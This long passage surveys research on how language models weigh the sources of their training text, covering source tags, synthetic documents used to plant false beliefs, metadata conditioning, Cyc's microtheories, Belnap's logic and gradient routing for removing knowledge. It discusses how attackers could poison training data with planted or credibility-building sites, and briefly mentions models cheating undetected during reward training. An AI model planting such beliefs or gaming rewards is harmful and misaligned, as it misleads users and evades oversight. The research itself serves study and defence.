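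The first word of each definition, a random string of six characters, played the part of the source. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so one might state that abc was Socrates while the answers described somebody who had lived in Britain. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and answers for 1,000 people under each tag. Nothing in the text stated which tag was reliable, so the model could learn this only by relating definitions to answers in other documents.
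2. In the second stage, it trained on new definitions for another 320 people under each tag, without any questions or answers. Treating the tags differently would not have helped it to predict this text.
3. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases and counted how often the model's answer was right for the person named in the definition.

The model got more answers right when the definition carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. The model had predicted the definitions equally well under both tags during training, but it was less likely to use those tagged unreliable to answer other questions, which is what matters for model belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although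 nobody had designed the training to do that.

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because the task depends on existing knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer conflicts with the definition. The effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, which is the number of documents the model processes before each change to its weights. It almost disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole training set. Models trained that way also did worse on all the other questions, so it is hard to tell whether batch size was the direct cause.

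When the alias came after the person's name, the researchers found no effect on direct questions about who the alias was, probably because a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Web pages don't put names and aliases in a fixed order, and the experiments used only artificial text, so the effect could well be weaker in practice.

The tags didn't have to be right every time to affect what the model learned. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though the answers in its training text agreed with the true definitions. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they agreed with the answers. A website could exploit a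 mostly accurate tag in the same way as Google's trust score, by building up a good record before publishing false claims.

Some of the results don't fit well with the idea that the model had learned whom to trust. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on people with an unreliable definition than on people with no definition. An ideal learner would have ignored the unreliable definitions, just as credibility-limited revision leaves beliefs unchanged when it rejects a claim. The model had partly absorbed them, probably because the name and the alias kept appearing together.

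The researchers also included a tag that the model first saw in the second stage. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They were unsure how to explain this. The reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one, so the result may depend on the order of training. If it holds more widely, a website with no history could influence a model at least as much as one with a good record.

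It is also unclear how the model makes the distinction. It might store the tag with each definition and check it before answering. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity during a question to identify which tag had come with the alias. The probe failed with the standard word order but succeeded when definitions put the alias before the tag.

Another possibility is that the first stage changed the weights so that learning a reliable definition also helps the model answer questions about it. The researchers compared the weight changes that a definition and its questions would each produce, and found them more alike when the definition had the reliable tag. If this is right, a document's source affects how much the model learns from it, but unlike a truth maintenance system, the model keeps no usable record of that source.

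### Famous names that made no difference

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic document fine-tuning and found very little. Their generated documents attributed a false claim to invented people and institutions. They had a language model rewrite the documents in several ways, changing as little else as possible, and then trained on each version:

| Change to the documents | Effect on the model's belief |
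|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No clear difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No clear difference |
| No names, affiliations or other signs of credibility | No clear difference |
| Everyday language instead of technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The drop after rewriting documents in everyday language was largest on a test that shows the model highly technical descriptions of the claim. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not have caused the drop.

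Other features of the documents mattered much more. In a related experiment, Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the story, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent, or having them support the claim more directly, substantially raised the model's belief in it, while making them more realistic helped much less. If the documents agree with each other and state the claim plainly, someone planting a falsehood might therefore gain little from imitating a famous institution.

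The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included thousands of answers in the same training run that confirmed or contradicted the text carrying each tag, so the model could learn how reliable each tag was. Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had learned about famous institutions in pretraining, where their names probably appear on false pages as well as true ones. The tags also came at the start of very short texts, while an institution's name could appear anywhere in a document of about 500 tokens.

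Slocum and colleagues also used far more documents than most of their plausible claims needed, so belief may already have been too strong for credibility to add much. A fairer test would use a few thousand documents, or two groups of sources that disagree.

The reliability of the text a label has marked may matter more than what the label says. The random tags had no meaning, so the model could learn what they signaled only from their track record. The warnings on Slocum and colleagues' false documents were clear, but they did little to weaken belief in plausible claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar when they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. The model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as the country where the person had lived.

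### Separating useful text from junk

A label can help a model even if it doesn't indicate whether the text is true. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, university, employer and a few other details. A program had chosen these facts at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, models stored about one bit per parameter.

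They then made seven eighths of the training text junk, which consisted of biographies of people picked at random from a separate pool of 100 million, most of whom were never picked. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models could store up to 20 times less information about these facts than they could without the junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, a 20-fold drop would be from 100 million bits to 5 million.

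Starting every useful biography with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2, so the same model would store about 50 million bits. Nobody had told the model what the token meant. Longer training helped as well:

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Reduction in capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, no labels | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
| Junk, no labels | 300 | 3-fold |
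| Junk, no labels | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 2-fold |
| Junk, useful text labelled | 300 | None |

*Compared with a model that saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk.*

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if every web page carried its domain name, models could detect by themselves which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment supports this for frequently repeated knowledge, since the junk facts were as accurate as the useful ones and differed only in being rarely repeated. By this standard, a false story on a thousand pages counts as useful text, and a site full of accurate but rarely repeated facts counts as junk. When the researchers replaced the junk with heavily repeated biographies of 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as they had with no junk.

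### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 percent of training, they put each document's domain name before its text but did not train the model to predict the name. They used ordinary text for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without labels. This phase was necessary because, when tested without labels, a model that always had them in training averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained on ordinary text throughout.

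With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The gain is useful to developers, but most of the tests measure general knowledge and reasoning. The most relevant test here is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Labels raised that score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but ordinary training on more text and choosing documents more selectively each raised it to 37.8. With only one training run of each kind, the difference is too small to show that labels protect a model from falsehoods.

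To find out why labels help, the researchers tried several others:

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Only the ending of the domain name, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string in place of each domain name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Topic, written by another model | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names, so the model didn't need to recognise "Wikipedia" to benefit. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents together. The model could still have learned something about the quality of the sources, because every Wikipedia page carried the same string, and Krasheninnikov's models learned to distinguish sources by random strings too.

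The topic labels are better evidence that the model isn't judging sources. A label such as "technology leader biography" could apply to both accurate and inaccurate pages, yet topic labels brought nearly the same gain. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful groups of documents or just organises what it learns better, without any information about which groups are good.

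The names do affect the model's answers when a user adds one to a question. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 percent with no label, 60.9 percent with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It had evidently learned to associate different sites with different kinds of answer. Addresses that the researchers made up, such as one for a fact quiz, also helped. Since those sites don't exist, the model must have responded to the words in their names, which anyone can choose.

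### Short prompts and coarse labels

Later work found that the benefits depend on the prompt and the label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With full web addresses as labels, the average score on nine tests rose from 46.7 to 47.8 percent when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 percent without them. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

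Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the role of the prompt. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. In training, half the strings came with labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically:

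| Choices revealed by the labels | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 50 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 82.4 |

*Percentage of completed strings that were grammatical.*

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given only five symbols. Probes of their internal activity showed that they were worse at identifying the grammar from a short text. This makes sense, since when labels often supply the answer, training does less to teach a model to infer it. With longer prompts, the models caught up, and those whose labels revealed three choices did slightly better than those trained without labels.

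A question like "When did the bridge open?" is also a short prompt, with few clues about what kind of document should supply the answer. Such questions are much less extreme than a prompt of five symbols from an artificial language, and in the tests on web text, labels didn't help with short prompts but didn't cause a collapse either. But Gao and colleagues reported most of their results with five examples in the prompt, the condition where labels look best.

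In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labels for quality and topic brought no clear benefit, whatever the prompt. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that those labels had been too coarse. Another model had rated each page's educational value, and the original labels rounded the rating to 3, 4 or 5. Training with the rounded labels gave an average score of 46.6 percent, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Labels that kept one more digit, giving values from about 25 to 50, raised the score to 47.3. More detailed topic labels had the same effect. Full web addresses were still slightly better, at 47.7, and combining them with the detailed ratings brought no further gain by the end of training.

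Like the quality classifiers used in filtering, these ratings don't measure whether a page is true. Some of the gain also came without any information about the document. Putting the same five new tokens before every text raised the average to 47.1 percent. The model's attention to those tokens differed between good and poor documents, which suggests that it had begun to distinguish them by quality on its own.

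### Answers that depend on the country

Two reliable documents can conflict because they describe different places. A page that says the school year starts in September is right about the United States but wrong about Australia. A model trained on pages from both countries may give the more common answer for both. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether labelling text by place can keep such answers apart, much as separate contexts did in the symbolic system Cyc.

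The researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. The test had 1,700 questions that didn't name a country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, using labels for two countries with different right answers, and counted how often the model's preference switched to the right answer for each country.

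Models with 1 billion parameters switched correctly on 6.0 percent of the pairs after ordinary training and on 7.8 percent after training with labels. Models with 3 billion parameters did so on 21.4 and 24.1 percent. Training with labels helped a little, but increasing the model's size helped far more, and even the best model failed on about three quarters of the pairs. The prompt also has to name the country, because otherwise the two versions of the question are identical. Nobody has tested whether the gain from labelled training persists in models as large as those companies now deploy.

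Most of the benefit came from the web address. On a separate measure, how well the model predicted news text, the address alone helped nearly as much as all three labels together, probably because many addresses contain a country code or a local name. But labels couldn't make up for missing text. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, the models predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels.

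Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using publication dates in the same way, so that a model could identify who was president in different years. Publication dates would also help with the population figures from 2010 and 2025, but not with the French duchy, because one of the two dates given for it is wrong.

### Sources named in the prompt

A model seems to disregard a bad source more easily when it reads the claim and its source together in a prompt, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before the question, the model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one. It did the same for new aliases without further training.

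Models also favor some sources over others, even when the sources are invented. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account, and measured how far this shifted the model's choice. They presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first table.

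All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Preferring institutions is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but anyone planting a site can easily call it a newspaper. Popularity is an even weaker guide, as Google's work on trust scores suggested.

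Schuster and colleagues let models answer that the question couldn't be settled, which would often have been sensible because the sources were invented and the details equally plausible. Most models still chose one of the tables most of the time, and naming the sources made little difference to how often most models abstained.

The models' preference for institutions was also easy to overturn, because repeating a claim from a less credible source could make them choose it over one from a more credible source. A truth discovery program that checks for copying would give the repeats little weight, and the same check could run on search results before a chatbot reads them. Schuster and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models to resist repetition. The fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and preserved at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences, even for types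 of source not included in the training.

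## Cyc's microtheories: contradictions kept in separate contexts

When two sources disagree, a program can keep both claims and store each with the conditions under which it holds. Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and colleagues began building in 1984, did this on a large scale. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what the team entered, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. People rarely write such things down because readers already know them, so the team wrote about a million of them by hand in formal logic.

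### Exceptions and certainty scores

At first, all the statements went into one common pool, which became harder to manage as it grew. Almost every everyday rule depends on unstated assumptions. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) gives the example "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", which assumes that the person is about to go out, has a free hand and isn't a baby, and that the wind is weaker than a hurricane. Lenat lists more than two dozen such assumptions and warns that such a list always seems complete before it is. Writing them all into every rule would take far too long, but leaving them out produces contradictions. For example, the rule that you can see other people's noses contradicts the rule that you can't see anything in total darkness.

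The team first tried to handle exceptions by giving each statement a certainty score. They knew that most of the probabilities were high, but not how high. Lenat describes how builders of such systems fall into using the fourth and fifth decimal places of these scores just to make one rule override another.

Scores from different authors were also hard to compare. Suppose one author gives the rule that birds fly a score of 0.95 and its exception for penguins 0.951, while a more generous author gives a doubtful rule about zoo animals 0.96. The program will rank the zoo rule above the other two, although nobody judged it to be more reliable. Because a program can compare any two numbers, 100,000 scored rules imply about 5 billion such rankings, and the authors will have thought about very few of them. Lenat found the scheme unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds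 of thousands of rules.

Cyc's builders replaced the scores with statements that are true by default. An author who had a reason to rank two statements could say explicitly that one was less likely than the other. To answer a question, the program collects arguments for and against each answer and applies rules about which arguments to prefer. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. In this example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. The program infers that Fred probably speaks Basque, because the argument from his city is more specific.

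This failure is evidence against scores that people invent one at a time, and much weaker evidence against probability in general. Cyc still used numbers where the team had real statistics. A truth discovery program or a language model calculates all its numbers from the same data by one procedure, so it avoids the problem of different people assigning scores differently, though its numbers can be wrong for other reasons.

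### Consistency inside a microtheory

In 1989, when Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, the team gave up on keeping the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. Each has a set of assumptions and statements that hold under them. The statements in a microtheory have to be consistent with each other, but they can contradict statements in other microtheories.

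A microtheory also inherits statements from more general ones, so a context for baseball games inherits everything in the context for sporting events. A local statement can override an inherited one. The most general context contains very little, because everything in it must hold unchanged in every other context.

Cyc answers each question from within a chosen context, using only what that context contains or inherits. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, when asked for the names of Jedi, Cyc can name several in the Star Wars context but answers that there are none in the real-world context.

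Suppose that a system like Cyc has four contexts:

- **Physics.** Unsupported objects fall, and gravity weakens with the square of distance.
- **A fantasy novel.** This inherits from physics and adds that bridges float without support.
- **A website called Gravity Daily.** This inherits only arithmetic and adds the site's claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.
- **The main context.** This contains what the program itself accepts about the real world. It inherits from physics and adds that Gravity Daily states the cube law.

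The same questions then get different answers:

| Question | Physics | Novel | Gravity Daily | Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an unsupported stone fall? | Yes | Yes | No answer | Yes |
| Does an unsupported bridge fall? | Yes | No | No answer | Yes |
| How strong is gravity at twice the distance? | One quarter | One quarter | One eighth | One quarter |
| Does Gravity Daily state the cube law? | No answer | No answer | No answer | Yes |

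Inheritance saves a lot of work in representing fiction. Lenat estimates that even in *Dracula*, 99.9 percent of objects, events and relationships follow the same rules as in the real world. The website's context has to inherit much less, or the program would attribute its own physics to the site, a mistake intelligence analysts call mirror imaging.

The last two rows show the difference between "the site says p" and "p". The main context includes the true statement that Gravity Daily asserts the cube law, which doesn't commit the program to the law itself. A language model in ordinary pretraining learns to predict the words of the claim itself, and often nothing in the text marks them as one site's opinion.

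### Lifting rules

In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, writes ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". He took this notation from R. V. Guha, who had built it into Cyc. For example, Holmes is an unmarried detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a married Supreme Court justice in the context of American legal history. A program can hold both statements because each includes its context.

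The notation also allows a program to work out the consequences of a claim it doesn't accept:

1. The main context contains ist(Gravity Daily, "gravity weakens with the cube of distance").
2. The program enters the Gravity Daily context, where it can use the cube law as if it were true.
3. It calculates that doubling the distance divides the strength of gravity by 2³, or 8.
4. It leaves the context and records ist(Gravity Daily, "at twice the distance, gravity is one eighth as strong").

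None of these steps lets the program conclude in the main context that gravity is one eighth as strong. For that, it would need a lifting rule, which specifies when a statement from one context also holds in another, and in what form. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, describe such rules as relating statements in a specialised context to possibly more general ones in the context outside it. One rule might be:

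If ist(Gravity Daily, p) and p is about Gravity Daily's own staff, then p.

This rule accepts the site's claims only about its staff. If those turn out to be false too, an author can delete the rule. The program can then drop whatever entered the main context through the rule, if it also records justifications, as a truth maintenance system does. It can still report what the site said.

A statement often has to change when it moves to another context, because it loses the assumptions of the old one. Lenat's example is the Heaven's Gate cult's belief that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A *New York Times* editorial would never assert this, but it could say that if the cult's beliefs are right, there is a UFO behind the comet. The lifting rule turns the missing assumption into an "if" clause. Another context, about infantry combat, assumes that everyone in it is a male soldier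 and includes the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. In a general context, this rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

Some contradictions disappear in the process. McCarthy describes two databases of jet engine prices, one from the US Air Force and one from General Electric, that make different assumptions about spare parts. If one price includes the parts and the other doesn't, a lifting rule can add the cost of the parts before the program compares them.

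### Belnap's four values

In 1977, the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed another way to handle contradictions, for a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. The program keeps conflicting reports about a claim together and marks the claim as true, false, both or neither, depending on those reports. Forbus and de Kleer's separate nodes for a claim and its negation give the same four combinations. Belnap also provided a logic for reasoning with these four values.

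In this logic, the program tracks support and opposition separately. "Not p" has support if p has opposition, and the reverse. An "or" statement has support if at least one half does, but it has opposition only if both halves do. In the bridge example, page A names Moreau as the designer, page D denies it, and no page mentions safety:

| Sentence | Support | Opposition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
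| Moreau designed the bridge | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Moreau did not design the bridge | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The bridge is safe | No | No | Neither |
| Moreau designed the bridge, or the bridge is safe | Yes | No | True |

In classical logic, the second and fourth sentences together imply that the bridge is safe. In Belnap's logic, an inference is valid only if support for the premises guarantees support for the conclusion. This inference is invalid because both premises have support and the conclusion has none. Page D's denial doesn't rule out that Moreau designed the bridge, because page A still supports it. The contradiction about the designer therefore doesn't imply claims about unrelated subjects.

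The drawback is that this step is no longer valid for any claim, even one that nobody disputes. Before using it, a program has to check that the half it is ruling out has no support.

The four values also discard information that microtheories keep. If one page gives a town's population for 2010 and another for 2025, a program that ignores the dates will label each figure "both". Separate contexts for the two years would show that the figures don't conflict. The label "both" also doesn't identify which sources disagree.

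Belnap's four values are not enough when sources report on other sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives reports from several of Belnap's computers. If one reports "true" and another reports "both", the server has to record a combination of values, and there are 16 possible combinations. The same could happen with web pages, since some state a claim and others describe a dispute about it. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) extends Belnap's approach with a fifth value for claims that nobody can know.

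### The cost of choosing a context

Microtheories require many more decisions than Belnap's values do. Someone has to choose a context for each statement, and Lenat reports that the people doing this found it slow and distracting. If they put a statement in the wrong context, the program gave wrong answers or failed to use what it knew. If they ignored the contexts, they ended up with a few enormous ones, which brought back the old problem.

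Dividing the knowledge too finely also causes trouble. Suppose one context contains the rule that bridges built before 1940 need a yearly inspection, and another records that a particular bridge was built before 1940. A program answering from a third context will not conclude that the bridge needs inspecting unless it can import both statements. Importing statements between contexts, called lifting, took so much computation that the early version of Cyc allowed only trivial cases.

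Questions need contexts too, since one like "Who is president of the USA?" has dozens of correct answers, depending on the date. Lenat suggests that when the user doesn't specify a context, the program should answer with a list of contexts and the answer in each. This would be accurate but tedious, and most users would want the program to guess which context they meant.

Lenat proposed describing a context by its position on 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and the source of its information. An author would choose 12 values instead of searching through thousands of named contexts. Even ten values per dimension would give a trillion possible contexts. Web pages now come with some of these values, and developers who label training text with web addresses or countries are using two of Lenat's dimensions.

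Writing the statements by hand probably took the most labor. By 1995, Cyc had taken about 100 person-years and produced a million statements, or roughly 10,000 per person-year. By 2023, it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements and about 10,000 named contexts. Larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent. At the 1995 rate, writing one statement for each of the roughly 2 billion items in a monthly release of Common Crawl would take 200,000 person-years.

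Reasoning also took a lot of computing time. Cyc had a general-purpose theorem prover as a last resort, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team eventually turned it off and relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs.

### What Lenat and Marcus proposed for language models

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy AI will have to combine language models with a system like Cyc. Three of their proposals concern training text:

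1. Cyc could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements that people rarely write down, and developers could train models on them.
2. It could remove text that it infers to be false before a model trains on it.
3. It could rewrite some false text as something true by adding the missing context.

The third would apply lifting rules to training data. "There is a UFO behind the comet" could become "Members of Heaven's Gate believed that there was a UFO behind the comet". This would keep information that a filter would throw away, and would suit novels, old statistics and reports of other people's opinions.

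Slocum and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt, because a notice at the top of each false document did little to stop models from learning plausible claims. But the sentences below the notice still stated the false claim as fact. Rewriting each of those sentences is a much stronger intervention and could well work better.

Cyc would need to understand ordinary English much better to do either kind of cleaning, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge. It would also miss many errors, because its hand-written knowledge is mostly general and it looks up most particular facts on the internet or in databases. It could reject a record of an employee hired before birth, but common sense can't determine whether a French duchy dates from 1492 or 1515. Looking up the date would bring back the original conflict between sources.

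Their strongest argument is that Cyc can show every step behind an answer, along with the source of each fact and rule it used. For a medical decision, this would let a doctor check the premises instead of trusting a fluent explanation. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started with statistical links, many of them spurious, between patients' mutations and their diseases, and looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. A chain might also predict something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records.

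Their argument from common sense has held up less well. They cite a chatbot that said Romeo commits suicide, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, argued in his tribute *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* that language models had already learned a great deal of common sense from patterns in text. He thought this strongly suggested that common sense didn't require structured logic. He suspected that models could generate many of Cyc's statements fairly well, though perhaps less efficiently and reliably. He had never managed to try Cyc, so this wasn't a comparison of the two systems.

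Models have improved greatly since then without a hand-built knowledge base. Some are now much better at admitting ignorance, which Lenat and Marcus also required, but others still guess on most questions they can't answer.

There is less evidence that models learn to separate contexts as cleanly as Cyc did. The small models in Mukherjee and colleagues' test usually failed to switch to the right answer for each country, though much larger ones may do far better. Even when a model of any size answers correctly, developers still have trouble tracing the answer to the documents it was learned from.

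*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara et al., 2025) reverses the roles that Lenat and Marcus gave the two systems. It uses a language model as the source of knowledge for a program that reasons with a paraconsistent logic inspired by Belnap. The program sends the model a simple claim and gets back separate answers on whether the model could verify it and whether the model could refute it. If the model could do both, its knowledge is in conflict, and if it could do neither, it lacks information. This method avoids the need to write a million statements by hand, and it keeps a contradiction in the model's answers from spreading through the reasoning. But the answers don't include the sources on either side, so the program can't tell whether the model learned the claim from a physics textbook or from Gravity Daily.

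## Separate parameters for separate kinds of text

A language model could keep a physics textbook's claims separate from Gravity Daily's if the two sources changed different parameters during training. In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter, but researchers have recently built models in which certain parameters learn mainly from certain text, so that developers can switch those parameters off later. These models are the closest that trained networks come to Cyc's separate contexts, although their designers mostly wanted to remove dangerous or private knowledge.

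Looking for such a division after ordinary training is less promising. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found small sets of components that a model needed for a fact in one task but not in others. Switching off one of these sets could remove a claim from some of the model's answers and leave it in others.

### Choosing which parameters a document can change

Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, which shows what change would improve the model's prediction of the text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or weakens the gradient in chosen parts of the network, depending on the text.

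Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Developers choose a kind of text whose effects they want to remove, such as biology, and reserve a small part of each layer for it. They then treat three groups of text differently:

| Text | Parameters that predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
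| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Trusted to contain no biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero. Training on the trusted text prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units.

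They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, they worked out how much less computing an ordinary model would need to perform equally well on each kind of article:

| Kind of article | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
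|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Culture, geography, history | −10 | −15 | 5 |

*Percentage of training compute effectively lost. High numbers are good in the first row and bad in the others.*

The masked model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 percent of the compute. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. It lost 5 to 6 percent on general subjects, which about 6 percent more training would make up. The filtered models gained on general subjects because they were trained with the same total compute on only the remaining text.

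The researchers then tried to restore the biology knowledge by fine-tuning each model on a mixture that was half biology. A model given a standard unlearning treatment after training needed only 13 million tokens of biology to return to the ordinary model's level. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million.

The masked model started out slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers adjusted for this, it took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology improved faster at first, so masking may have hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it. Most of the knowledge was still about as hard to restore as if the model had never trained on the labelled articles.

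### Absorption

Masking is most useful when the labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With masking, much of what the model learns from a missed document still goes into the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They explain it in three steps:

1. Labelled text teaches the reserved part something useful about a subject.
2. The reserved part is also active when the model predicts unlabelled text on that subject, so it improves the prediction.
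3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal state. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so in effect less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

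In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. The gradients also fit the explanation, since Spanish text produced much larger changes in the reserved part than English text did, even with the masking turned off.

This could help against planted documents. If the labels missed 250 of them and leakage were 0.5 to 2 percent, they would affect the rest of the network about as much as one to five documents would in ordinary training. But that assumes the missed documents resemble the labelled ones as closely as one Spanish story resembles another, and an attacker would try to make planted documents look different from the labelled ones.

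Absorption also depends on the reserved part being active when the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, an older design that sends each document through only one of several separate modules. Unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject went through the general module, which learned the subject from them. As a result, removing the module reserved for that subject eliminated the model's knowledge of it only when every document had a label.

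Labels can also wrongly mark harmless text for removal. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the Spanish experiment. When the labels missed some of the Spanish, masking removed more of it than filtering did, but the masked models were usually worse at English. When the labels caught all the Spanish, filtering removed it just as well and did less damage. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar method, used while training models with rewards, suppressed even kinds of cheating that their monitor couldn't detect.

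### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Selective masking is designed for permanent removal, but a microtheory also has to be usable. With the settings from the Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before removal, performing only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. Looser masking raised that figure to 70 percent before removal, but also raised the figure after removal from 1 percent to 12 percent.

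Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model that is meant to work well in both states. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, gives each layer a large core that is always on and several small modules that developers can switch on or off. In their main experiment, training followed two rules:

- **Text on a special subject, such as virology.** The core and the virology module predict the text together. It always changes the module, but changes the core only half the time.
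- **General text.** The core predicts the text and learns from it. A fifth of the time, a randomly chosen module is also active and learns from it, which helps the core work well whether or not a module is on.

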